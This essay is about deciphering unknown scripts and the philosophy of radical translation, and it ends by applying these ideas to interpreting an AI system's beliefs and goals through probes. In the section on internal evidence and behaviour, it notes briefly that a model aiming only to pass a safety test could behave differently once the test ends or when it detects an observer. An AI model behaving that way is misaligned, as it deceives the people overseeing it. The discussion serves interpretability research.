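Linear A, the older Cretan script from which Linear B developed, shows what might have happened to Ventris if the Linear B tablets hadn't been in Greek. The two scripts share about 60 signs, so scholars can guess the pronunciation of much of a Linear A tablet, but they don't know what the words mean. Another 13 signs have no accepted sounds, according to AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026). The article reports a claim by Tom Di Mino, a self-taught AI engineer whom its author knows socially, that the language was an extinct forerunner of Hebrew. Specialists at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing the claim in June.

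Leman Altuntaş (2026) reported on the news site Arkeonews on a study of the Phaistos disc, a stamped clay disc from Crete. Brent Davis of the University of Melbourne had assigned experimental sounds to all 45 of the disc's distinct signs and found that the text could then closely resemble Linear A. Shannon's method suggests some caution. If each distinct sign stands for a different one of 60 syllables, choosing the sounds takes about 232 bits, and the whole text is only about 240 signs long. To narrow the choice to one set of sounds, a decoder would have to recognise nearly one bit of redundancy per sign in a language that nobody understands.

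The Indus script is in a worse position, because scholars disagree about whether it records a language at all. *How Non-Linguistic Is the Indus Sign System?* (2026) puts the number of surviving inscribed objects at about 4,000, mostly seals, tablets and pottery from present-day Pakistan and north-western India, with fewer than five signs each on average. In 2004 Steve Farmer, Richard Sproat and Michael Witzel argued that the signs were emblems of some kind. No bilingual text has been found. The computer scientist Rajesh Rao gets emails every week from people who say they have deciphered the script, according to the BBC article *A million-dollar challenge to crack the script of early Indians*. The government of Tamil Nadu is offering the million-dollar prize.

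The latest viral claim to have deciphered the Indus script came on 24 November 2026 from Siva Raj, a data scientist who worked with the AI model Claude. According to National Geographic's *Has Indus Script Really Been Cracked?* (2026), Raj assumed that most signs stand for whole words and that many seals contain names and titles. Claude guessed what each sign depicts, for example a fish, translated the guesses into Old Tamil, Sanskrit and Munda, and looked for the language whose names fitted best. Tamil fitted best, and Raj says he can read nearly two-thirds of the inscriptions. As a control, he and his collaborator scrambled the signs and ran the test again. But Harsha Garlapati, an information architect, ran the same code with Japanese and found that it could "read" a seal in that language too. Scrambling the signs tests only whether their order matters to the method, so it can't rule out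 that an unrelated language would do just as well.

An earlier Sanskrit reading, self-published by a writer called Yajnadevam, failed a different check. Nehrdich (2025), in *Most recent iteration of the same claim*, ran the supposed sentences through a program that analyses Sanskrit grammar. The program failed on fewer than 10% of sentences from genuine Vedic texts, but it did about as badly on Yajnadevam's readings as on random German, and worse than on Latin. Nehrdich spent only an evening on this and says it isn't a publishable evaluation, but the gap between the Vedic texts and Yajnadevam's readings is large.

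### Can statistics identify a language?

Without a bilingual text, many researchers have studied the statistical patterns of the Indus signs. In 2009 Rao and colleagues measured their conditional entropy, which is how uncertain a reader is about the next sign after seeing the current one. It is low for a rigid code and high for a random sequence. The Indus signs fell in between, along with samples of real languages, and the researchers took this as evidence of language.

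*On the Non-Specificity of Statistical Measures Used in Script Decipherment* (Raghavendra, 2026) tests this kind of inference on SIGIL, an invented system designed not to be a language. SIGIL generates inscriptions for an imaginary administration. A seal might name a god, then a guild, then a rank and an allowance of goods. Every inscription has a meaning, but no sign stands for a sound or a word. The 3,000 texts average 4.6 signs.

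Raghavendra listed 54 methods from the Indus debate before scoring any. Only six had a clear pass mark and an Indus result that he could reproduce. All six put SIGIL in the same category as the Indus signs, though one of them classifies both as non-linguistic. He also reconstructed the entropy measures, whose published descriptions left more room for interpretation, and SIGIL again gave Indus-like results. These results show that a system can pass such tests without being language, but not how often real emblem systems would pass, because he designed SIGIL with the published statistics in mind.

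He then tried to read SIGIL. A search program gave every sign a letter and adjusted the letters until as many inscriptions as possible split into dictionary words. It succeeded with most of the collection using an English dictionary, and also using Sanskrit and Tamil ones.

Shannon's formula allows this if the standard for an acceptable reading is loose enough. SIGIL's main collection uses 419 different signs, and assigning one of 26 letters to each takes 419 × 4.7 ≈ 1,970 bits. Dividing by 3.2, the redundancy of proper English in bits per letter, gives a unicity distance of about 615 signs, and the collection has 13,717. A standard that accepts dictionary words in any order is much easier to meet, and letting some inscriptions fail makes it easier still. Each relaxation lowers the redundancy and lengthens the distance. If the standard rules out less than about 0.14 bits per sign, even 13,717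 signs won't be enough to settle on a single reading.

Some claimed decipherments have relied on arguments of this kind. *Cracking the Indus Script*, in Popular Archaeology, compares the script to a crossword, where only a few letters fit each square. This describes redundancy fairly, but a crossword has many solutions if the solver may choose the dictionary and leave some answers blank. A better check is to try the key on new material, as Blegen did. When Raghavendra worked out keys from part of the collection and applied them to inscriptions he had held back, they did worse, and different runs gave the same sign different letters.

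A dispute about much older marks involved similar issues. Bentz and Dutkiewicz (2026), in *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs*, studied crosses, dots, notches and other marks on 260 objects from caves in south-western Germany, including tools, flutes and ivory figurines. They measured the variety, predictability and repetition of the marks and compared them with modern writing and with proto-cuneiform, the accounting signs of early Mesopotamia. Their software distinguished the cave marks from modern writing almost perfectly, but when distinguishing them from the earliest proto-cuneiform, of about 3500 to 3350 BC, it did no better than always guessing the more common label.

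Bentz and Dutkiewicz don't claim that the marks are writing, and they accept that statistics alone can't settle what the marks mean. Even a much better understood system may yield little. The best translation they can give of an early Mesopotamian tablet is "some number of vessels of unknown content". Scholars can get that far because later signs developed from those on the tablet, whereas the cave marks have no known descendants.

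It isn't clear that even the statistical match is real. One of the sequences in the paper is

XX_vvvvvvvv_vvvv

which stands for two crosses, eight notches and four notches on different parts of an object. The underscores are the researchers' own, but their software counted them as signs. With the underscores included, 11 of the 15 neighbouring pairs are repeats, a rate of 0.73. Without them it is 12 out of 13, or 0.92. Koplenig (2026), in *Coding choices and short-sequence artifacts undermine claims of a conventional Paleolithic sign*, found that after this correction 67% of the cave sequences consisted of a single sign repeated.

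Koplenig also thinks the match comes from the length of the sequences. A typical cave sequence has eight signs and a typical early tablet seven, which is too few to estimate how predictable a system is. He tested this by replacing the cave marks with throws of a loaded die, in sequences of the same lengths, and the throws matched the proto-cuneiform in the same way.

That leaves the question of whether the marks meant anything. Bentz and Dutkiewicz report that crosses occur on horses, mammoths and tools but never on human figures, while dots occur on human figures and big cats but never on tools. They argue that people must have handed down this preference over thousands of years. This is the stronger part of their case, because the dice don't account for the preference. But Sproat and Núñez, in *Symbolic precursors to writing*, point out that the study included no purely decorative patterns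 for comparison, and a decorative tradition could also favour certain marks on certain objects. Sproat had earlier found that the painted stars on Pennsylvania barns can look like a sign system on many such measures. Núñez adds a photograph of wood where acorn woodpeckers have drilled what look like neat rows of 12, 13 and 7 holes.

### Finding the rule behind a file

The binary file that LessWrong's readers solved in two days contained 2,095 numbers and no language. A single rule produced all but the first three numbers.

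The rule works on a queue that starts with 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5. At each step, call the two numbers at the front x and y. If either is more than 2 away from zero, remove x and put x/2 at the back. Otherwise remove both and put xy + 1, x − y and y − x at the back. The first four steps go like this:

| x and y | Is either more than 2 from zero? | Added to the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 and 2.1 | Yes | 0.65 |
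| 2.1 and −0.5 | Yes | 1.05 |
| −0.5 and 0.65 | No | 0.675, −1.15, 1.15 |
| 1.05 and 0.675 | No | 1.70875, 0.375, −0.375 |

The file lists the numbers in the order they joined the queue. The winning program has fewer than 500 characters and the file has 16,760 bytes, so there is practically no chance that a wrong rule that short would match the file. The proposed readings of the Indus script lack this kind of support, because each one needs a long list of sign values and still leaves many inscriptions unread.

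The familiar number format gave the solvers a considerable head start. Computers commonly store a number like 1.3 in 64 bits, with one for the sign, 11 for the rough size and 52 for the digits. The last byte of each block was almost always 63, 64, 191 or 192, which is what this format produces for numbers close to zero. Once somebody had recognised the format, anyone could read the values and compare them, seeing for example that 0.65 was half of 1.3.

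Someone who read the same blocks as whole numbers would have got 4,608,533,498,688,228,557 and 4,604,029,899,060,858,061. Halving a number in this format usually lowers its whole-number reading by exactly 2⁵², so a patient decoder might have noticed a constant difference. But the additions and multiplications, which make up most of the rule, would have been very hard to spot.

The organiser soon posted a second file, meant to be much harder, and said he would be "shocked if anyone solved this one". Nobody seems to have posted a solution. He had also pointed out that a file can be nearly impossible to decode even if a short program made it. For example, the programs that generate random-looking numbers for encryption are designed so that their output reveals as little as possible about the rule that produced it.

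### Recovering the shape of a message

A decoder who can't find the whole rule may still be able to find the layout. Hector Zenil and colleagues developed the method that picked out the right width for the Arecibo picture, and Hutson (2023), in *Here’s how we could begin decoding an alien message using math*, explains how it works. A hundred bits could form a single line, a 10 × 10 square, a 4 × 5 × 5 block and so on. The computer tries the possible layouts and scores each for order in two ways:

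- For local order, it cuts the layout into small patches and looks each one up in a catalogue of trillions of tiny programs. The more of these programs produce the patch, the more orderly it counts as.
- For overall order, it measures how far an image compressor can shrink the whole layout.

The team enlarged the Arecibo picture to 138 dots across, and the score peaked most sharply at 138. In another test, the original width of 23 still stood out after they flipped a quarter of the bits. The method also worked on other images, an audio file and a three-dimensional medical scan.

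Zenil told Hutson that it could solve such problems "in seconds and with no human intervention", but his later work makes it look less automatic. In *Reconstruction of Geometric and Structural Aspects of Undeciphered Messages by Information-theoretic Methods*, Zenil and Uthamacumaran (2026) applied the local score to the Arecibo message again, and the best raw result was a width of 11. Because layouts of different shapes don't divide equally well into patches, the researchers then shuffled the bits 99 times at each width and compared the real score with the scores produced by chance. After this correction the best width was 23. They also report that in an earlier test on six other images, the correct width was always among the top three but ranked first for only four.

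Zenil and Uthamacumaran then turned to ancient objects. On the Phaistos disc, carved lines divide the signs into groups. A model trained on one face ranked real dividing points on the other above false ones 76% or 86% of the time, depending on the face, where guessing would give 50%. With khipu, the knotted cords of the Andes, they hid which cord some of the other cords hung from and tried to work it out from the knots. They were right 8.75% of the time, compared with 7.87% by chance. They don't present any of this as decipherment, and the groups on the disc may not be words.

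A complexity score also has trouble identifying a text's reading direction. The ideal measure of complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence. A program that prints a text forwards needs only a short, fixed addition to print it backwards, so the two versions are almost equally complex however long the text is. Practical scores for the two versions may differ more, but Zenil and Uthamacumaran warn that a single difference can't establish which way an ancient text was meant to be read.

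## Can several incompatible readings fit all the evidence?

A longer message helps a codebreaker because each extra letter rules out some of the wrong keys. The American philosopher W. V. Quine argued that more evidence might not settle a translation in the same way. He thought a linguist could observe everything people ever do with a language and still have several dictionaries that fit all the observations but contradict one another.

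### Gavagai

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider understands. He called her task radical translation. A rabbit runs past and somebody says "Gavagai". She guesses that this means "Look, a rabbit", and checks the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in other situations and noting whether people assent or dissent. Suppose she has already worked out their words for "yes" and "no". Her notes might look like this, with the answer that each possible translation predicts:

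| What is in view | Actual answer | Rabbit | White thing | Animal | Undetached rabbit part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A white rabbit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A brown rabbit | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A brown owl | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| A brown rabbit's foot on a string | No | No | No | No | No |

The brown rabbit rules out "white thing" and the owl rules out "animal". But "undetached rabbit part" fits the same answers as "rabbit", and more rows won't separate them, because anyone who can see a rabbit can also see parts that are still attached to it. The same is true of "rabbit stage", meaning a brief slice of a rabbit's life.

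Quine calls what the linguist can establish this way "stimulus meaning." The stimulus meaning of "Gavagai" is the set of stimulations, such as patterns of light on the eye, that would prompt a speaker to assent to or dissent from it. "Rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" fit this stimulus meaning equally well, so it can't determine what the word refers to.

Even stimulus meaning depends on some similarity between the two minds. Different people have different nerves, so Quine couldn't require the same stimulation in both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine* entry, he worked on this problem on and off for thirty-five years and eventually required only that occasions which are similar for one person are usually similar for the other. He suggested that evolution could explain why they are. A linguist studying an alien or a neural network couldn't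 rely on that explanation. Shown two rabbits and an owl, she would group the rabbits together, but her subject might group the brown rabbit with the brown owl.

A more specific question may not settle what "gavagai" means, because the linguist has to ask it in the local language, which she is still translating. Suppose she points to the rabbit's ear and then its foot, and asks whether this gavagai is the same as that one. If she has translated "is the same as" correctly, a "yes" suggests that the word means the whole animal. But the phrase she uses might mean "is part of the same rabbit as", and then "yes" is also the right answer about two rabbit parts. A rival translator can keep the rival reading by changing both dictionary entries together.

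Philosophers still disagree about whether a stronger test could rule out the rival translations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* lists Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor among those who tried to strengthen the test, and Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard among those who thought that further adjustments to the dictionary could always defeat it. The adjusted dictionaries soon become very odd, but Quine answered that a linguist who prefers "rabbit" is assuming that the speakers are enough like her to have a short word for rabbits and none for rabbit parts. That assumption is safe with other people, but a decoder facing an unfamiliar mind has much less reason to make it.

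### Relabelling the whole language

The rabbit example depends on rabbits and their parts always appearing together, but Quine's later argument needs no such coincidence. It uses a proxy function, which assigns each object another object as its proxy, with no two objects sharing one. Reynolds, in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, quotes Quine's definition of a proxy function as "any explicit one-to-one transformation" of the objects in the world.

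Suppose the world contains only a wet cup, a dry spoon and a dry plate, and the spoon is on the plate. The proxy of the cup is the spoon, the proxy of the spoon is the plate, and the proxy of the plate is the cup. Here are two ways to read a small language:

| Word | Usual reading | Shifted reading |
|---|---|---|
| *Pim* | The cup | The spoon |
| *Tek* | The spoon | The plate |
| *Sul* | The plate | The cup |
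| *nar* | True of wet things, so of the cup | True of the proxies of wet things, so of the spoon |
| *vo* | True of a thing and what it is on, so of the spoon and the plate | True of the proxies of such a pair, so of the plate and the cup |

On the usual reading, *Pim nar* means that the cup is wet. On the shifted reading, it means that the spoon is the proxy of something wet. Both are true. *Tek vo Sul* is also true on both readings, while *Tek nar* and *Sul vo Tek* are false on both. Watching for longer won't show which reading is right. If somebody dries the cup, *nar* stops being true of anything on either reading, so *Pim nar* becomes false on both at the same moment.

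In an example from Davidson, an interpreter takes "Rome" to refer to the area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" to be true of areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. If the interpreter shifts all the other words to match, everything anyone has said about Rome keeps its truth value.

Earlier, the equation x − y = 1 settled which of two numbers was x, because the two letters have different roles in it and the minus sign has a fixed meaning. The two names in *Tek vo Sul* also have different roles, but the sentence doesn't settle what they refer to, because the shifted reading changes the meaning of *vo* along with the names. If the decoder could establish independently that *vo* means "is on", the shifted reading would fail, because the plate isn't on the cup. So the argument works only if every word, and even every gesture, is open to reinterpretation at the same time. If a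 speaker touches the cup and says *Pim*, a defender of the shifted reading must add that these people touch a thing to indicate its proxy.

### Is there a right answer?

These examples show underdetermination, but Quine argued for indeterminacy, the stronger claim that no fact makes one reading the right one. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected in 1968 that every scientific theory goes beyond its evidence. Physicists don't conclude from this that there are no facts about tables and trees, and he saw no more reason for translators to conclude that there are no facts about meaning.

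Quine replied that translation has an additional problem. He argued that two linguists who accept the same complete theory of physics could still disagree about which theory a foreign speaker holds, because different theories can predict exactly the same observations. Their shared physics wouldn't settle the disagreement. Since Quine also held that the physical facts fix all the facts, he concluded that neither linguist would be right or wrong.

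Robert Kirk objected that this conclusion follows only if matching people's responses to what they observe captures all the facts about translation. Anyone who grants that has already accepted indeterminacy, so the comparison with physics adds nothing. John Searle, Simon Blackburn and others pointed out that Quine's argument also applies to one's own language. If it works, English speakers can't know whether they mean rabbits or rabbit parts by "rabbit", which is very hard to believe.

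Quine's restriction to outward behaviour seems the weakest part of his argument. Two speakers might give identical answers about gavagai while one brain keeps a single record for each animal and the other keeps one for each visible part. An interpreter who could look inside would have a reason to translate them differently. Looking inside doesn't help in the same way with the proxy functions, because someone could also relabel what the brain's records stand for.

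Quine never denied that people can translate successfully in practice. Davidson went further and denied that indeterminacy threatens the reality of meaning. The same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit, and nobody concludes that temperature is unreal. This is a reasonable answer when one reading takes "Rome" to refer to Rome and another to an area 100 miles south, because a careful user of either reading would expect the same sentences to be true. It is less reassuring when two readings imply different beliefs on the speaker's part.

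### How charity separates belief from meaning

Donald Davidson, a student of Quine's, called his own version of the task radical interpretation. A person says "Es regnet" ("It is raining") partly because of what they believe about the weather and partly because of what the words mean. An interpreter who knew either the belief or the meaning could work out the other, but the interpreter of an unknown language knows neither. In *Belief and the Basis of Meaning* (1974), Davidson therefore required a theory that interprets a speaker's words and specifies some of their beliefs at the same time.

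He allowed the interpreter slightly more evidence than Quine did. The interpreter may know which sentences a speaker holds true, and when, but not what the sentences mean. Many different combinations of meaning and belief can therefore fit the same evidence. If someone calls emeralds "blue", either they mean green by "blue" and are right about emeralds, or they mean blue and are wrong. The interpreter could ask about the sky as well, but that answer will also depend on both meaning and belief.

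Davidson started from the principle of charity, which Neil Wilson had named in 1959. The interpreter first assumes that the speaker is rational and has beliefs broadly like the interpreter's own. If the speaker says "Es regnet" and can see rain, the speaker probably believes that it is raining. The interpreter can provisionally attribute that belief, use it to infer what the sentence means, test that meaning on other occasions, and revise both the belief and the meaning.

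Charity allows an interpreter to attribute some false beliefs to a speaker. Suppose a speaker says "Es regnet" on ten rainy days, and once when a garden sprinkler is hitting the window. The phrase might mean "water is hitting the window", which would make the speaker right all eleven times, or "it is raining", which would mean they made one understandable mistake. If the speaker goes outside, sees the sprinkler and takes the remark back, the second reading better explains the retraction, even though it gives them a false belief.

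This works well when the interpreter can recognise the mistakes as understandable, but it is more doubtful as a general truth about minds. In *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, McGinn argued that if interpretation had to be charitable, some old philosophical worries could never arise, such as that we might be wrong about the whole external world. He thought these worries do make sense, so a mind can in principle be more mistaken than charity would allow.

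### Solving for Karl

David Lewis, another American philosopher, gave the interpreter far more evidence. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), he imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl: the position and history of all his particles, what light and sound reach him, how he moves, and how he would have moved in other circumstances. The problem is to find Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Lewis wasn't proposing a practical method. He wanted to know how far the physical facts determine the others, and thought that six principles connect them:

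| Principle | What a good interpretation of Karl does |
|---|---|
| Charity | Gives him the beliefs and desires that he ought to have, by our standards |
| Rationalization | Gives him beliefs and desires that provide good reasons for his behaviour |
| Truthfulness | Has him try to say that a lion is present only when one is, and expect the same of others |
| Generativity | Builds the meanings of his sentences from a finite and fairly simple set of rules |
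| Manifestation | Makes his beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say |
| Triangle | Keeps his beliefs and desires the same whether we state them in his language or in ours |

A small example shows why Lewis needed more than one of these. Karl has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains food. Let p be his estimate of the probability that the food is in the left box, and let u be how much he values getting it, with a negative number if he would rather avoid it. An empty box is worth nothing to him. The left box then has an expected value of pu and the right box (1 − p)u, so the advantage of the left box is

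pu − (1 − p)u = (2p − 1)u

Karl takes the left of two boxes, one of which contains food. Here p is the probability he assigns to the food being on the left, and u is the value he places on getting it. He may want the food and think it is on the left (p = 0.9, u = 10), or dislike it and think it is on the right (p = 0.1, u = −10). Either way, the left box has an expected advantage of 8, which explains his choice. Replacing p with 1 − p and u with −u never changes the advantage, so we can't tell which reading is correct just by showing that his choice was rational.

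The principle of charity can decide between the readings. The physical facts include the light that reached Karl's eyes. Suppose they show that he watched somebody put the food in the left box. He ought then to believe that the food is there, so under charity p is high and u must be positive. Lewis preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires from all his behaviour first, and the meanings of his words afterwards. He thought Davidson relied too heavily on language. If no step-by-step method worked, an ideal interpreter could try every complete interpretation and keep those that fitted all six principles.

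Lewis also adapted the principle of charity to people whose experience differs from ours. Instead of giving Karl our beliefs, as a crude version would, his version looks for one way of learning from evidence that would produce our beliefs from our evidence and Karl's from his. It treats basic values the same way, allowing for differences in training, such as whether Karl has learned to like raw eel. Someone who has heard only lies about a city can therefore have many false beliefs about it and still be easy to interpret.

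David Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a harder case. Researchers found a layer of a language model that was important for its answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and altered that layer so the model answered "Rome" instead. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. An interpreter who knew about the alteration could reasonably say that the model had acquired a false belief. But when researchers prompted it with "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with the Eiffel Tower. The interpreter could know why the model went wrong and still not know whether such an inconsistent disposition is a belief.

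Lewis's principles come from common-sense ideas about people, and he claimed only that almost every human being has an interpretation that fits those principles. A very different mind might have none. In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he also admitted that he had stated the problem in "an unduly individualistic way", because the person being interpreted belongs to a kind with many other members. Someone decoding a solitary mind would have no other members to draw on.

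Lewis accepted some indeterminacy. Two grammars might give Karl's whole sentences the same meanings but divide them into parts differently, or two interpretations might each fit the principles imperfectly. But he refused to accept that two interpretations could fit all the principles perfectly and still disagree about Karl's beliefs, desires or the truth conditions of his sentences. If anyone proved that they could, he wrote, this would show that we had not yet found all the principles. No example could refute a view held this way. It is reasonable for a decoder to look for another constraint when two readings fit equally well, but Lewis did not prove that there will always be one.

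### Putnam's challenge and natural properties

Hilary Putnam thought that no further constraint of the kind Lewis wanted could fix what words refer to. His argument starts, like Quine's, from the fact that we can permute what words refer to without changing which sentences are true. He used it against realists, who hold that a theory might pass every possible test and still be false. He argued that if the only requirement on what words refer to is that the theory come out true, some choice of references will always meet it.

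The sentences *Pim nar*, *Tek vo Sul* and "not *Tek nar*" can all be made true using any three objects, say a shoe, the Moon and a sparrow. *Pim* can name the shoe, *Tek* the Moon and *Sul* the sparrow, with *nar* true only of the shoe and *vo* true only of the Moon and the sparrow, in that order. As Lewis says in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), this method works for almost any theory in almost any world. It fails only if the theory contradicts itself or the world has too few things in it. A decoder therefore learns very little from finding a reading that makes every sentence true, unless something limits what the words can stand for.

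One popular limit is causal: a word refers to the thing that causes people to use it in the right way. Putnam replied that this is just more theory. The sentence "words refer to their causes" also consists of words, and a new set of references can make that sentence true as well. Lewis answered that Putnam had confused a constraint with a description of it. Reference has to conform to the constraint itself, whatever anyone does to the sentence describing it. (In the same way, a locked door keeps people out even if somebody reinterprets the word "locked" on the sign.)

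Lewis preferred a constraint based on the things that words refer to. The members of some groups share real similarities, as pieces of gold do, while other groups are arbitrary, such as Lewis's example of the coffee in his cup, some ink, a sparrow and his left shoe. Groups like the "grue" things, which are green up to a certain date and blue after it, fall in between. Lewis thought that natural groups are better candidates for reference, and that a group is more natural the shorter the chain of definitions connecting it to basic physical properties. On his view, the correct interpretation is the one that best balances referring to natural groups with making what people say true.

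This settles the case of the spoon and the plate, because "wet" has a shorter definition than "proxy of a wet thing", which makes the usual reading better. It helps much less with gavagai. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents rabbits as the more natural choice in Lewis's theory, but in a footnote to his 1984 paper Lewis wrote that rabbit parts seem "only a little, if any, less eligible" than rabbits. He expected moderate indeterminacy to remain, partly because the balance between naturalness and truth is vague.

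Putnam called Lewis's privileged groups "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Lewis answered that physics claims to discover such groups, for instance the things that share a certain charge. That is a fair reply about charge, but most words are much further from basic physics, and a mind with different senses and purposes might have good use for a group that looks arbitrary to us.

### Reading an AI's beliefs and goals

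Nobody has complete physical facts about a person, so Lewis treated the problem of Karl as hypothetical. AI researchers can get much closer to complete facts about a network, since they can inspect its parts as well as its behaviour. Chalmers proposes using these facts, and relevant ones about the network's surroundings, to work out what an AI system believes and wants. He calls this propositional interpretability. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that it is hot outside.

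Incompatible readings can fit the same set of active concepts in a network. If researchers detect *kill* and *humans*, the network might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if they identify the whole proposition, they still need to know whether the system believes it or has it as a goal, because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one that aims to start a war.

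The ideal would be what Chalmers calls a thought log. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. The log couldn't be complete, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes infinitely many other things, such as that either it is raining or the Moon is made of cheese. Researchers would have to record only the active or important thoughts. Chalmers also wants the log to allow new kinds of attitude, since "belief" and "desire" may not fit AI systems well.

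Probes can already supply a few entries. In one experiment that Chalmers discusses, researchers trained a network on the board game Othello and trained probes to detect from its activations whether, for example, there was a black disc on square e4. When they changed the activations to indicate a white disc, the network's moves were more consistent with a white disc on that square. Another group built probes that could identify names and countries separately and match them, for instance to show that Greg lives in Italy.

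Probes need labelled examples, though, and researchers can easily get these for a board game but not for most of what a language model might believe. Goals are even harder, because training a probe for them in the same way would require examples of a network whose goals researchers already knew.

A probe's success also leaves open what its result means. To decide that, Chalmers turns to theories of content, which try to explain what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another. Most of them rely on one or both of these principles:

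- **Information:** a state represents what it reliably goes along with. The Othello pattern occurs when there is a black disc on e4.
- **Use:** a state represents what the system uses it to deal with. When researchers changed the pattern, the network moved as if the disc had changed.

Information works well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as democracy, because it's unclear what the state should correlate with. Use works better for abstract ideas but often leaves several interpretations open. Under one common rule about use, a system wants whatever its actions would bring about if its beliefs were true. This rule defines goals in terms of beliefs, so applying it to behaviour alone leads back to the problem of Karl's two boxes.

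Probes might resolve this ambiguity. If a researcher can read from the network where the AI believes the food is, that fixes p, and the AI's choice then shows whether u is positive. The probe replaces the charity used to interpret Karl, so the researcher doesn't have to assume that the AI believes what a person would believe in its place. The researcher also doesn't have to assume charity about desires, which would be a poor assumption in research meant to find out whether the system has dangerous goals.

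A complete record of the network might still not determine what the AI means. Putnam argued separately that two people could be internally identical but mean different things by "water" if the lakes and rivers around one of them contained a different substance that looked the same. Chalmers suggests including facts about the AI's surroundings where researchers have them, and otherwise using a description that fits both cases, such as "the clear liquid around here".

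### Does internal evidence need behaviour?

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that researchers can identify what a probe finds as a belief without much broader evidence from behaviour. They are partly worried about the choice of labels. In the Othello work, researchers got very different results when they labelled the discs "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, rather than black and white.

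Those labels are related in much the same way as green and grue. "Mine" means black when it is Black's turn and white when it is White's, so it seems the more contrived of the two to somebody who thinks in colours. To a network that predicts the moves of both players, "black" may be the contrived one, since it means "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. A researcher who trusts their own sense of what is natural could therefore choose the worse label. (Researchers have also measured how many different explanations fit the same network, and a relabelling can affect tools that put activations into words.)

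Friedman and Duede's main example is the difference between believing a claim and accepting it, which means treating it as settled for some practical purpose, whether or not one believes it. A hiker who thinks a mushroom is probably safe may still accept that it is poisonous when deciding what to cook. Both guide action and can occur across many subjects, so a probe that separates true statements from false ones may be detecting either. The usual way to tell them apart is to vary the circumstances, because belief should change with the evidence, while acceptance also changes with what is at stake.

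They find similar trouble with intentions. In one study, a language model writing a rhyming couplet selected "hat" as its last word, but "cat" continued to influence what it wrote. The philosopher Iwan Williams took such results as a sign that the model wasn't committed to its plan as a person would be. Friedman and Duede reply that people often carry out one plan while keeping another available in case it fails. The measurement fits both descriptions, and they think researchers would have to observe the model in a wider range of situations to choose between the two.

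They model this on an argument about neuroscience by John Krakauer and colleagues (2017), who discuss fish that sense their surroundings with an electric field. Researchers had been applying signals to the whole fish. They realised only after watching fish catch prey that such signals resembled communication from other fish, while prey produced much more localised ones. When they applied localised signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism. Recording every nerve cell under the original conditions would not have shown it at work.

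Friedman and Duede recommend varying a language model's prompts, available tools and preceding conversation. They cite a 2025 study by Jiayi Geng and colleagues, who asked models for their views and gave them related choices, such as whether to use disposable cutlery. After the models debated or read about the subject, both their stated views and their choices shifted. This finding is useful to anyone deciding how far to trust a model after a long conversation. It is weaker evidence about what a model believes, because Friedman and Duede themselves say that the results can be stated without assuming that models have beliefs.

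Chalmers could answer that his proposal already includes behaviour. His starting facts cover outputs as well as internal states, and the Othello researchers tested their probe by watching the network's moves. He could add that behaviour is ambiguous too, since a model that has the goal of helping and one that has the goal of passing a safety test may behave the same way until the test ends. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that a system may behave differently when it detects an observer, and they don't reject research on internal mechanisms.

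Their best reply is that researchers who can test under any condition still have to work out which conditions to try. The researchers studying electric fish had a working method and suitable equipment, but they needed to see a hunt before they knew which signal to apply. Observing behaviour can likewise help AI researchers decide which rival interpretations to test.

The mushroom case suggests one such test. Researchers could give a model the same evidence about a mushroom but vary what depends on its answer, from a quiz score to whether someone eats the mushroom. They would record both the model's advice and the state that their probe labels "true". If the advice became more cautious while that state stayed the same, this would support reading the state as a belief. If the state changed with the stakes, acceptance would be the better reading. Neither Chalmers nor Friedman and Duede report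 such a test, and Friedman and Duede regard designing suitable data for one as a research problem in itself.

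## Can two systems be matched by structure alone?

Many interpretations can make every sentence of an unknown language true, but a decoder usually has a second system to compare it with, such as their own language or a neural network they already understand. If the two systems describe overlapping worlds, the relations among the symbols in one may match those in the other. The decoder could then pair the symbols without a dictionary.

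Suppose each system has only three symbols, and the decoder knows only the distances between them. In one system, A is 3 from B, B is 4 from C, and C is 5 from A. In the other, X is 4 from Y, Y is 5 from Z, and Z is 3 from X. Only B and X are at distances 3 and 4 from the other two symbols in their systems, so B must match X. In the same way, A matches Z and C matches Y. The other five ways to pair the symbols all get at least one distance wrong.

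If both triangles had sides of 5, 5 and 3, two pairings would work, because the ends of the short side could change places. With three equal sides, all six would work. Measuring the equal sides more precisely wouldn't help, but a fourth point at a different distance from each corner would leave only one pairing. (Quine's shifted readings would survive even this, since they reinterpret the relations along with the names. The matching assumes that distance means the same thing in both systems.)

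Embeddings supply such distances for real languages. One program can learn embeddings for French words from French text alone, by placing words close together if they occur in similar contexts, and another can do the same for English. The two clouds of points may have much the same shape but different orientations, because training determines only the words' positions relative to one another.

Let X be a table with one column of numbers for each English word, and Y the same for French. If the decoder has a dictionary and has put the columns in matching order, the remaining task is to find the rotation W that minimises the mismatch

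‖WX − Y‖

This has an exact answer, W = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of YXᵀ, a standard way of splitting a table of numbers into two rotations and a stretch. (Here "rotation" includes mirror images.) Without a dictionary, the decoder must also find the pairing P that puts the French columns in the right order, and so has to minimise

‖WX − YP‖

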